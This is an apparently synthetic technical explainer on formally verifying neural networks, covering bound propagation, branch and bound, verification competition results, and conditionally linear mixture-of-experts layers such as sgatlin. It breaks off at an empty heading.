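# Conditionally linear architectures and the formal verification of language models

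## What it means to verify a neural network, and what conditional linearity promises

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set. It grew out of the formal verification of software and hardware, where an algorithm either proves that a system meets its specification or produces a case in which the system fails. Verification is now practical for small feedforward networks, which pass numbers through a fixed series of layers, but it is less advanced for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first algorithm for verifying transformers. Six years later, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) described transformer verification as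 still at a very early stage.

Much of the difficulty of verifying a neural network comes from its nonlinear steps. Some recent language-model layers have fewer of them. For each token, such a layer picks a few small linear maps and applies only those, so it is linear, or nearly so, once the maps are chosen. These layers are called conditionally linear, and linear functions are the easiest to verify.

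### Properties

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A network satisfies the property if every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call these the precondition and the postcondition, terms from program verification.

For an image classifier given a photograph of a red traffic light, the input set could contain every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small number ε, and the condition could be that "red light" keeps the highest score. The choice of input set affects which failures a proof can rule out. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from red to green. A proof about small changes to all pixels need not rule out this failure, because it involves a large change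 to one pixel.

Text comes in discrete pieces, but a language model converts each piece into a vector, its embedding, and a vector can move continuously. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and the candidate next words "Paris" and "Lyon". The input set contains every sequence of vectors in which each vector lies within distance ε of its original. The condition is that "Paris" outscores "Lyon":

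score of "Paris" at x − score of "Lyon" at x > 0, for every x in the set.

Liu and colleagues state robustness for text classifiers in the same form. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier can guarantee the property. In practice these radii are small. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate that the radii of 0.001 to 0.002 in their experiments are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. An input set of that size contains only slightly displaced versions of the same prompt and no other actual text.

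### Testing, bounds, complete proofs and probabilistic certificates

Testing runs the network on individual inputs. One failure refutes the property, but no number of successes proves it, because each test covers one input vector and the input set usually contains infinitely many (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). An adversarial attack is a more efficient form of testing that deliberately searches for a failure, but it has the same limit. A verifier also looks for a counterexample, and it proves the property by showing that none exists.

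A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. The sound methods that need the least computation compute bounds. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. For a linear layer, it finds the lowest possible output by combining each positive weight with the lowest value of its input and each negative weight with the highest.

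The ranges from interval propagation can be too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second layer adds those results. The true output is 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. Interval propagation treats the two intermediate values as independent, though both depend on the same inputs, so it gives each the range −2 to 2 and computes an upper limit of 4. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because it returns "unknown" when checking true properties such as whether this output stays below 3.

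Soundness is easy to lose as models get larger. Zhang and colleagues report end-to-end results for GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their results across several layers depend on an error term that they estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor. They also derive a looser formula that would bound the term outright. They describe the results as sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. But a sample can miss the worst input, so the results are good evidence that falls short of proof by the strict definition.

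A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. (Usage varies. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it recognises every true property, whether or not it is also sound.) The usual method is branch and bound: where the bounds leave the answer open, split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. A toy network from Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, is small enough to follow by hand. It uses the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and it computes

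−ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 0. Interval bounds give at most 0 for the first term and at most 1 for the second, so the bound on the output is 1 and the verifier returns "unknown". It can then split on the ReLUs. If x₁ is negative, both ReLUs return zero, so the output is 0. If only the first ReLU is active, the output is −2x₁, and if both are active, it is −x₁ − x₂. Both expressions are at most 0 in these cases. The fourth combination cannot occur, so the property is proved. If the property were instead that the output stays above −0.5, the verifier could return the input (0.3, 0.7) as a counterexample, since the output there is −0.6.

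This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general, and complete verifiers can take exponential time. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. Even so, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge. Szász and colleagues also proved that a guarantee about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the same network runs on rounded numbers.

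A probabilistic certificate gives up certainty so that it can cover larger models. The main technique is randomized smoothing, which *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies to text. The procedure masks a random selection of the prompt's tokens, has the model classify what remains, repeats this many times and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, changing up to d tokens cannot overturn it, because many of the masked copies hide the changed tokens. The number d is again a certified radius. The guarantee applies to the vote over masked copies, so it guarantees little about a single ordinary run of the model. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the procedure samples only some of the possible masks. Unlike the bound-based and solver-based methods in *CertMoE*'s comparison, randomized smoothing needs no access to the model's internals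 and works on large language models.

### Why a linear network is easy

Imagine a network with no activation functions. Each layer computes an affine function, meaning a linear map plus a constant, and a chain of affine functions is itself affine:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The difference between two of the network's output scores reduces to c·x + d, where c is a vector and d a number, no matter how deep the network is. To verify that one score stays higher than the other, we only need to find the smallest value of this expression over the input set. If linear inequalities describe the set, finding that minimum is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If the minimum is positive, the property is proved, and if not, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample.

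If the input set is a box, in which each coordinate may move by at most ε from a starting point x⁰, the minimum even has a formula. Each coordinate moves in whichever direction hurts, so the worst case is

c·x⁰ + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

If the score difference is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and the starting point is (1, 1), the difference starts at 2 and can fall by at most 5ε. So the property holds for every ε below 0.4 and fails at 0.4, where the scores tie. The interval calculation also concerned a purely linear network, but it gave 4 instead of 2 because it bounded one layer at a time instead of first multiplying the layers together.

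A purely linear network is of little use because many linear layers can do no more than one. ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Swisa and Katz explain that fixing which ReLUs are active turns the whole network into one affine map, which is easy to verify, but N ReLUs allow up to 2^N activation patterns.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding for each. In GPT-2 small an embedding has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in this model, and Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, sets out what each block does to the vector x at one position:

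x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + feedforward(normalise(x′))

The "x +" and "x′ +" are residual connections, which add each result to what was already there. This addition is linear, so a verifier can handle it easily.

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes it nonlinear, because the divisor changes with the input.

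Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Each attention head applies linear maps to the normalised vectors to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. The product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. Each score and each weighted value is therefore a product of two factors that both depend on the input. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) identifies softmax attention as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than feedforward networks, and notes that exact methods do not scale to it.

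The feedforward layer treats each position separately. In the standard design it applies an affine map, an activation function and a second affine map.

After the last block and a final normalisation, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token an output score, or logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the dot product of the final vector with the difference between their rows, so the output condition in the "Paris" and "Lyon" example is linear in that vector.

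### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward layer in a block with several alternatives, called experts, and a router chooses only some of them for each token. In the standard design, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes it, the router is one linear map that gives every expert a score for the token. Top-k routing selects the k experts with the highest scores. The layer runs only those, multiplies each output by a gate weight that it computes from the scores with a softmax, and adds the results.

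Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, and k = 2. If a token's scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the router selects A and B with gate weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, and the layer returns 0.67 times A's output plus 0.33 times B's. If a small change in the input moves the scores to 2.0, 0.8 and 0.9, the router selects A and C instead, and the layer computes a different function. Smaller changes that leave A and B selected still shift the gate weights.

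Wang and colleagues argue that such switches undermine existing certificates because the perturbation changes the function under study. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, standard attacks defeated more than 30% of the certificates that earlier smoothing methods had issued for mixture-of-experts models. Those failures are a serious concern, but the explanation seems doubtful. A routed model is still one fixed function of its input, with different formulas in different regions, and the theory behind smoothing requires nothing more. Sampling error or approximations in the earlier methods could also account for the failures. To prove a property of a routed model deterministically, a verifier has to cover every selection that some input in the set can trigger.

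### The hope

In most mixture-of-experts models, each expert is a small feedforward network with its own activation functions, so knowing which experts are selected does not make the layer linear. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) removes those activation functions, which makes the layer linear once both the selection and the gate weights are known. The routing pattern is the record of which experts are selected at every routed layer and token position. If fixing the routing pattern made a whole network affine, a verifier could check each pattern by solving a linear program over the inputs that produce it. The three-expert layer has only three possible pairs of experts, while a layer of ten ReLUs has up to 1,024 activation patterns. If this advantage carried over to real models, a complete proof might need far fewer cases than it does now.

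Both conditions are open to doubt, since gate weights vary with the input, attention and normalisation stay nonlinear, and real models have many more than three experts. The value of the idea depends on three questions:

- How much smaller is the number of cases, in a single layer and then across the depth of a model and the length of a prompt?
- Which properties could a verifier then check, and do any of them matter for safety?
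- What still prevents a proof when the feedforward layers are no longer the obstacle?

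## How branching on ReLU activations limits complete verifiers

A ReLU network with N undecided neurons can have 2^N activation patterns, but branch and bound rarely checks them one at a time, because a single bound can cover many patterns. The time a proof takes is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time to bound each one. Researchers have greatly reduced both since 2017, and conditionally linear layers would have to reduce them further.

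### The steps of a modern verifier

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, set out the loop that the leading tools run. Given a network, a box of inputs and a property, it goes as follows:

1. Bound every neuron's input. For each ReLU, compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u that hold for every input in the box.
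2. Mark the unstable neurons. If l is at least 0, the ReLU only passes its input on. If u is at most 0, it always returns zero. Both cases are linear, so the verifier can treat the neuron exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable.
3. Relax each unstable neuron. Replace its ReLU with linear inequalities that every true pair of input and output satisfies.
4. Bound the output of the relaxed network. If the bound satisfies the property, this subproblem is finished.
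5. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxed network breaks the property and run the real network on it. If the real network breaks the property too, the search ends with a counterexample.
6. If it does not, pick one unstable neuron and create two subproblems. In one, the neuron's input is at least 0, and in the other it is negative. Repeat the steps for each.

When no subproblem remains, the property holds.

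The usual relaxation in step 3 is the triangle. If x is the neuron's input and z its output, the inequalities are

z ≥ 0

z ≥ x

z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The first two bounds hold for any ReLU. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies above the ReLU's graph. The three bounds enclose a triangle, and the relaxed neuron may return any value inside it. The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l).

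A linear program can use all three inequalities at once. Li and colleagues point out that linear programming solvers run mainly on ordinary processors, while a fast verifier bounds thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Fast tools therefore keep a single lower line, z ≥ αx, with an adjustable slope α between 0 and 1. Any such slope gives a valid lower bound, because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. The verifier can therefore search for the slope that gives the tightest bound.

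Step 4 needs no solver when each ReLU has one line above it and one below. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. To find an upper limit, the verifier works backwards from the output layer by layer, replacing each neuron output with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative, until it has a linear function of the network's inputs. The formula for a purely linear network then gives the worst case over the box.

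### A worked example

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two identical neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y = z₁ − 2z₂. Since z₁ and z₂ are always equal, y equals −ReLU(x) and never exceeds 0. The property to verify is that y is at most 0.25.

Both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. In the formula for y, z₁ has a positive coefficient and takes the upper line, while z₂ has a negative one and takes the lower line αx. This gives

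y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2αx = 0.5 + (0.5 − 2α)x.

Over the box, the right-hand side reaches 0.5 + |0.5 − 2α|. This gives a bound of 2 for a slope of 1, 1 for a slope of 0, and 0.5 for a slope of 0.25, which is the best slope. A linear program with the full triangle also returns 0.5. It relaxes each neuron separately, so at x = 0 it allows z₁ to be 0.5 while z₂ is 0, even though the two neurons always agree in the real network. Running the real network at x = 0 gives y = 0, which is not a counterexample either, so the verifier has to split.

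The verifier splits z₁ at x = 0. Where x is negative, both neurons return 0 and so does the network. Where x is at least 0, both neurons return x, so y = −x, which is at most 0. The upper bound on y is now 0 on both sides of the split, which proves the property.

The two neurons could in principle have four activation patterns, but one split was enough. Fixing z₁ also fixed z₂, because both depend on the same input.

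### The worst case

In the worst case, each split fixes the state of only one neuron, and no bound is tight enough to close a branch early. The search tree then has 2^N leaves for N unstable neurons. With 50 unstable neurons, that is about 10^15 linear programs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that this difficulty is inherent in the problem rather than in a particular algorithm. They considered whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies another. In verification, the second set describes a violation of the property. They concluded that this question is NP-complete. This means that every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the question is at least as hard as every other problem with such certificates.

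The conclusion was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate. An input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that some violating input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. A linear program can then check whether some input produces both that pattern and the violation.

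The other half of the proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the puzzle is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. Since network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the translation needs a small subnetwork that rules out everything except 0 and 1. The original subnetwork did not do this, because its output fell in the permitted range for every input from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

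ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile published an extended version that repaired this half in another way, but the gap about the size of the input remained.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even for networks whose weights and biases are limited to three fixed values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). Their expanded paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved that short certificates also exist for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces.

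If the number of ReLUs stays fixed while the rest of the network grows, verification can be done in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange's argument gives an algorithm that tries every activation pattern and solves a linear program for each. This is the best theoretical support for replacing activation functions with linear maps, although a router adds more cases to check.

Violations have short certificates, but nobody knows of equally short ones for true properties, and most complexity theorists doubt that they always exist. A proof can therefore need an enormous search tree even when a slightly stronger property has a short counterexample.

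### Why most searches stay far below the worst case

The main idea of the Reluplex verifier was to put off splitting. Earlier logic-based solvers treated each ReLU as an either-or choice and could end up trying every combination (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Reluplex instead keeps a tentative value for every variable and allows the input and output of some ReLUs to be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs one violated ReLU at a time, which may violate other constraints that then need repair (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2019). It splits a ReLU into its two phases only when repairs do not settle the question. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases no split is necessary.

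Current tools depend more on pruning. If a bound closes a branch after k splits, the verifier can skip all 2^(N−k) activation patterns below it, where N is the number of unstable neurons. With N = 50, closing one branch after ten splits removes about a trillion patterns.

Splits can also determine the state of other neurons, as in the worked example, and a well-chosen split can rule out a branch immediately. Swisa and Katz show this on their toy network, −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₂ is never negative. Suppose the verifier is checking for an output of −0.5 or less. Splitting on the first ReLU immediately rules out the inactive side, because both ReLUs then return zero. Splitting on the second ReLU instead rules out neither side, because both contain inputs that produce such an output. It also leaves the first ReLU undecided when x₂ is larger than x₁, though the first ReLU must be active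 when x₁ is larger.

Verification can be much faster in practice than the worst case suggests. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results from the field's annual competition, including those for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300 activation patterns, or about 10^90. In the original experiments, a query took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

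Another benchmark in the competition, SAT ReLU, turns random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer, much as the hardness proofs do. Four tools solved all 100 instances, so a network can belong to a provably hard class and still be quick to verify. This is consistent with the theory, since random formulas of that size are also easy for modern logic solvers.

### What each technique saves

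**Bound propagation** reduces the time per subproblem. The best-known methods are the CROWN family, which includes the basis for the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN. CROWN performs the backward substitution with fixed slopes. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them slightly in whichever direction tightens the bound. In the worked example, this adjustment lowers the limit from 1 or 2 to 0.5.

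β-CROWN makes use of the splits. After a split, a subproblem has an extra condition such as x ≥ 0, which the formula for a box ignores. In the worked example, the branch with x ≥ 0 has y = −x. The maximum of −x over the whole box is 1, at x = −1, but that point lies outside the branch. β-CROWN therefore adds a multiple of the condition to the bound. Since x is at least 0 in this branch, −x is at most −x + βx for any β ≥ 0, and with β = 1 the right-hand side is 0 everywhere. In such a small example the verifier could simply have shrunk the box. A condition on a neuron deep inside a network usually cuts the input set at an angle that no box can follow, and the same trick still works there.

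Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values from the relaxation, which reduces the number of subproblems. In the worked example, the inequality z₁ ≤ z₂ is true, and adding it to the relaxation gives y = z₁ − 2z₂ ≤ −z₂ ≤ 0, which proves the property without any split.

Ferrari and colleagues explain that relaxing neurons one at a time fundamentally limits precision, and that only joint inequalities over several neurons can overcome this limit. They found that these inequalities sharply reduced the number of splits and raised the share of inputs they could certify by up to 28% on difficult networks. The benefit was greatest for large networks with many unstable neurons, where any single split has little effect. The extra inequalities make each bound slower to compute, so they are worthwhile only when they remove enough subproblems. α,β-CROWN now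 includes two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

**Branching heuristics** also reduce the number of subproblems, by choosing better neurons to split. Li and colleagues give a case where splitting the neuron with the widest input range is the wrong choice. Neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, and both affect the output equally. Suppose the relaxed network breaks the property at a point where A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The relaxation's upper line there is above A's true output by 1 and B's by 2, so splitting B removes twice as much of the error that is blocking the proof. Their method scores neurons by their error at such points, and it reduced search tree size and running time on two standard image datasets.

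*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spends more time on each choice, testing a shortlist of splits two levels deep before picking one. In Marabou, one of the two verifiers tested, the method counts how many other neurons become stable. A split that stabilises *a* neurons on one side and *b* on the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favours balanced splits, since five on each side scores about 2.3, while nine and one scores about 0.8. The trials are slow, so the method uses them only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice repeats work in every branch below. At best, it solved 57% more instances than existing heuristics.

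A trial split can also show that another neuron needs no split, because a neuron that is active on both sides is active on the whole subproblem.

Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the splits. They penalized each choice by the number of splits that followed, as a fraction of the maximum possible. On the ACAS Xu networks, the agent reduced average verification time by 6% to 56%, depending on the setting and the heuristic they compared it with. They trained it on about 5% of the queries for the same networks, so this approach suits a user with many queries about one model.

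Verifiers can also save time by reusing earlier work. To find a certified radius, a verifier checks the same property on a series of input boxes of different sizes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records each combination of neuron phases it has ruled out. A combination ruled out for a large box is also ruled out for any smaller box inside it, so the verifier can skip it when checking the smaller box. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

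These gains are useful, but most are constant factors, and the worst-case running time doubles with each additional unstable neuron. A verifier that runs 1.9 times faster can handle about one more such neuron in the same time. Joint inequalities and splits that settle many neurons at once can do better when the network has structure to exploit, but there is no guarantee that it does.

### The state of the art in 2026

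Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the year before, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

Vibecheck came second, with 2,279 points and 3,108 instances solved. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Most of its techniques were already known, though the team thinks its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver may be new. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Research groups had previously taken years to build a competitive verifier, so AI may greatly reduce the work of adapting these tools to unusual architectures.

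The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
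| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

safeNLP is the benchmark closest to language models, but it does not involve verifying one. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 ReLUs. One version of the classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. Each property requires the classifier to give the right label throughout a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN settled every property within 20 seconds, proving 418 and refuting 662, so in most cases the classifier was not robust.

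The vision transformers have two or three layers and only three attention heads per layer, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of the 200 queries. The designers had made the set harder by removing queries that simple methods could already prove. Ferrari and colleagues note that branch and bound is complete only for piecewise linear activation functions, and the softmax in attention is not piecewise linear.

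The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these queries, although it came tenth overall. The competition's organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a proof. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already knew the answer. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition results do not show whether ACT's proofs are correct. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

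Konstantin Kaulen proposed a benchmark that gives the clearest data on how often a complete verifier runs out of time. He trained six image classifiers with certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the 60,000 queries (2,994) reached the limit. The rate for the worst network was 14%.

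The 5% average understates the difficulty of verification, since these networks were favorable cases. Many of the other queries were also easy because the network already misclassified the image, which is enough to disprove robustness there. For the worst network, α,β-CROWN certified 60% of the test images and left 14% undecided, which is a substantial gap. Kaulen describes complete verification as a growing bottleneck for research on certified networks, because better training is of little use if nobody can prove the guarantee.

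### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Complete verifiers branch on unstable neurons, and whether a neuron is unstable depends on the set of inputs being checked. A parameter that multiplies a value inside a linear step adds arithmetic but no branches. So although VGG16 has more parameters than GPT-2 small, and α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 query, this does not show that verifiers are ready for language models of that size.

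Some of the VGG16 queries let a single pixel change. For such a small input set, most of the network's ReLUs presumably stay on one side of zero, so the verifier can treat them as linear. Perturbing every pixel by a larger amount could make millions of the same network's neurons unstable. The 18 successes therefore give little information about VGG16 beyond those 18 input sets.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the number of inputs. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all of them. With two inputs, a verifier can divide the input square into small tiles instead of splitting neurons. There are also fewer activation patterns to find. Each ReLU in a first layer divides the input plane along a straight line, and N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces. For 128 ReLUs, that is at most 8,257 patterns,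 compared with 2^128, or about 10^38, if every combination could occur. As the number of inputs grows, the number of possible patterns rises quickly and tiling becomes impractical. Ferrari and colleagues say that for inputs with many dimensions, splitting ReLUs is far more efficient than splitting the input.

SuperSimple, one entrant in the competition, searches for counterexamples and computes α-CROWN bounds but never branches, so its results show which problems need branching. On a set of malware classifiers with 100,000 to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have 13,000 parameters, it proved 54 while α,β-CROWN proved 139. The smaller networks needed far more branching. Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Branching is probably the largest cause of that difference, though SuperSimple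 also ran on slower hardware and used fewer techniques.

The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so two unstable neurons can replace a linear step. The two leading tools still solved all 120 instances, with three times the usual time limit for the rewritten ones. NeuralSAT solved only 108, and PyRAT, another established tool, solved 94.

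Kaulen's results show that the size of the input set alone is not decisive either. He trained two of his networks for perturbations of 8/255 of the pixel range and two for 2/255, on the same dataset. The queries with the larger perturbation timed out much less often, at 1.3% compared with 7% and 14%, probably because training for a larger perturbation forces more neurons to be stable, although Kaulen does not report how many were. That stability came with lower accuracy, as the networks trained for the larger perturbation classified about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84% and 85% for the other two.

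Conditionally linear layers would address the problem by removing the ReLUs instead of training them to be stable. But current verifiers are not built for routers. The competition's NN4Sys benchmark includes networks that help a database find records. The original system used one network to choose which of several others to run, much as a router chooses an expert. Verifiers handled this switch badly or not at all, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network instead.

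## Language-model layers that become linear once the routing is fixed

A ReLU is a small router that uses the sign of its input to select one of two linear experts, the identity or zero. Every ReLU network is therefore conditionally linear, and the regions in which it is affine are convex with flat sides, as *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) explains. A layer of 4,000 ReLUs makes 4,000 separate on-off choices per token, while a routed layer makes one or a few joint choices.

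### ReLU networks as mixtures of linear experts

In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) prove that the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of gated linear experts. There is one expert for every path from the input to the output that passes through one neuron per hidden layer. Each expert multiplies the input by the product of the weights along its path, and its gate is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. The toy network from Swisa and Katz, −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has two such experts: −2x₁, which is on when x₁ is positive, and x₁ − x₂, which is on when x₁ exceeds x₂.

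In a deeper network the gates are harder to describe, because whether a neuron in layer three is active depends on the ReLUs in layers one and two. The inputs that activate a given path can form two disconnected pieces. Yadav and colleagues avoid this with a deep linearly gated network, in which one network without activation functions computes the gates and another computes the values. Each path is then active on a single convex region, whatever the depth.

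Linear gating would help a verifier, because in a ReLU network the ranges it computes for the neurons' inputs get looser with depth. In a linearly gated network, every gate depends on the sign of a linear function of the original input, so the worst-case formula for a box of inputs gives that function's exact range. The loss of accuracy also seems modest. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a five-layer linearly gated network reached 73.2% test accuracy, compared with 72.2% for the ReLU network and 40.8% for a purely linear one. On a larger architecture, linear gating did slightly worse than ReLUs.

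Yadav and colleagues also tried a version in which each expert returns a constant instead of a linear function of the image, and it reached 72.2%. Only the gates distinguish between images in that network, so simplifying the experts leaves a verifier with almost as much to check. Gated linear networks, an earlier design, also depend on gating. *Gated Linear Networks* (2019) notes that without it, their layers would collapse into one linear map.

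Top-k routing also differs from a ReLU in that it can make the network's output jump at the boundary between two selections of experts. A ReLU switches off exactly where its output reaches zero, so the switch causes no jump. A top-k router drops an expert when another expert's score overtakes its own, and the dropped expert's contribution is generally not zero at that point.

### Why ordinary experts do not help

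Standard experts keep their activation functions, which are harder to handle than ReLUs. *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the usual design, in which each expert is a two-layer network with a SwiGLU activation. SwiGLU applies two linear maps to its input, passes one result through the Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Swish is a smooth curve, so it can't be split into a finite number of linear pieces. Even with the routing fixed, a verifier must therefore handle thousands of nonlinear units inside the selected experts.

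### How sgatlin works

Schug removed the activation functions and shrank each expert to a single neuron. The resulting layer, sgatlin (for "sparsely gated linear"), replaces every feedforward layer in the transformer.

Each neuron i has an input vector and an output vector of the same length as the token's vector z. It takes the dot product of z with the input vector and multiplies the output vector by the result. The layer adds up the selected neurons, each weighted by its gate weight gᵢ:

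output = Σ gᵢ (inᵢ · z) outᵢ, summed over the selected neurons.

To choose the neurons, the layer first compresses z into a query of 128 numbers. Scoring thousands of neurons separately would take a lot of computation, so sgatlin uses product keys. These arrange the neurons in a square grid, compute one score for each row and one for each column, and give each neuron the sum of its row and column scores. Suppose a grid of nine neurons has row scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and column scores of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5. The top two neurons are both in the first row, with scores of 3.0 and 2.8. The layer computes six scores instead of nine in this example, and 200 instead of 10,000 when there are 10,000 neurons. The top k neurons must also lie in the top k rows and top k columns, since any neuron outside them scores lower than k others, so the final selection needs only a short list of candidates.

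Schug selects k = 8 neurons per channel in all experiments. With the gate weights held fixed, a channel's eight neurons together act as a matrix of rank at most 8, so its outputs span at most eight independent directions. The full layer adds the outputs of 16 parallel channels, which share a query but have their own neurons and keys. Each token therefore uses 128 neurons per layer, and the layer's effective matrix has rank at most 128.

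Under Schug's scaling formula, a model of about 4 billion parameters has 14 layers, token vectors of 896 numbers, and 10,000 neurons in each channel. A token uses 128 of the 160,000 neurons in a layer, or 0.08%.

### How well sgatlin performs

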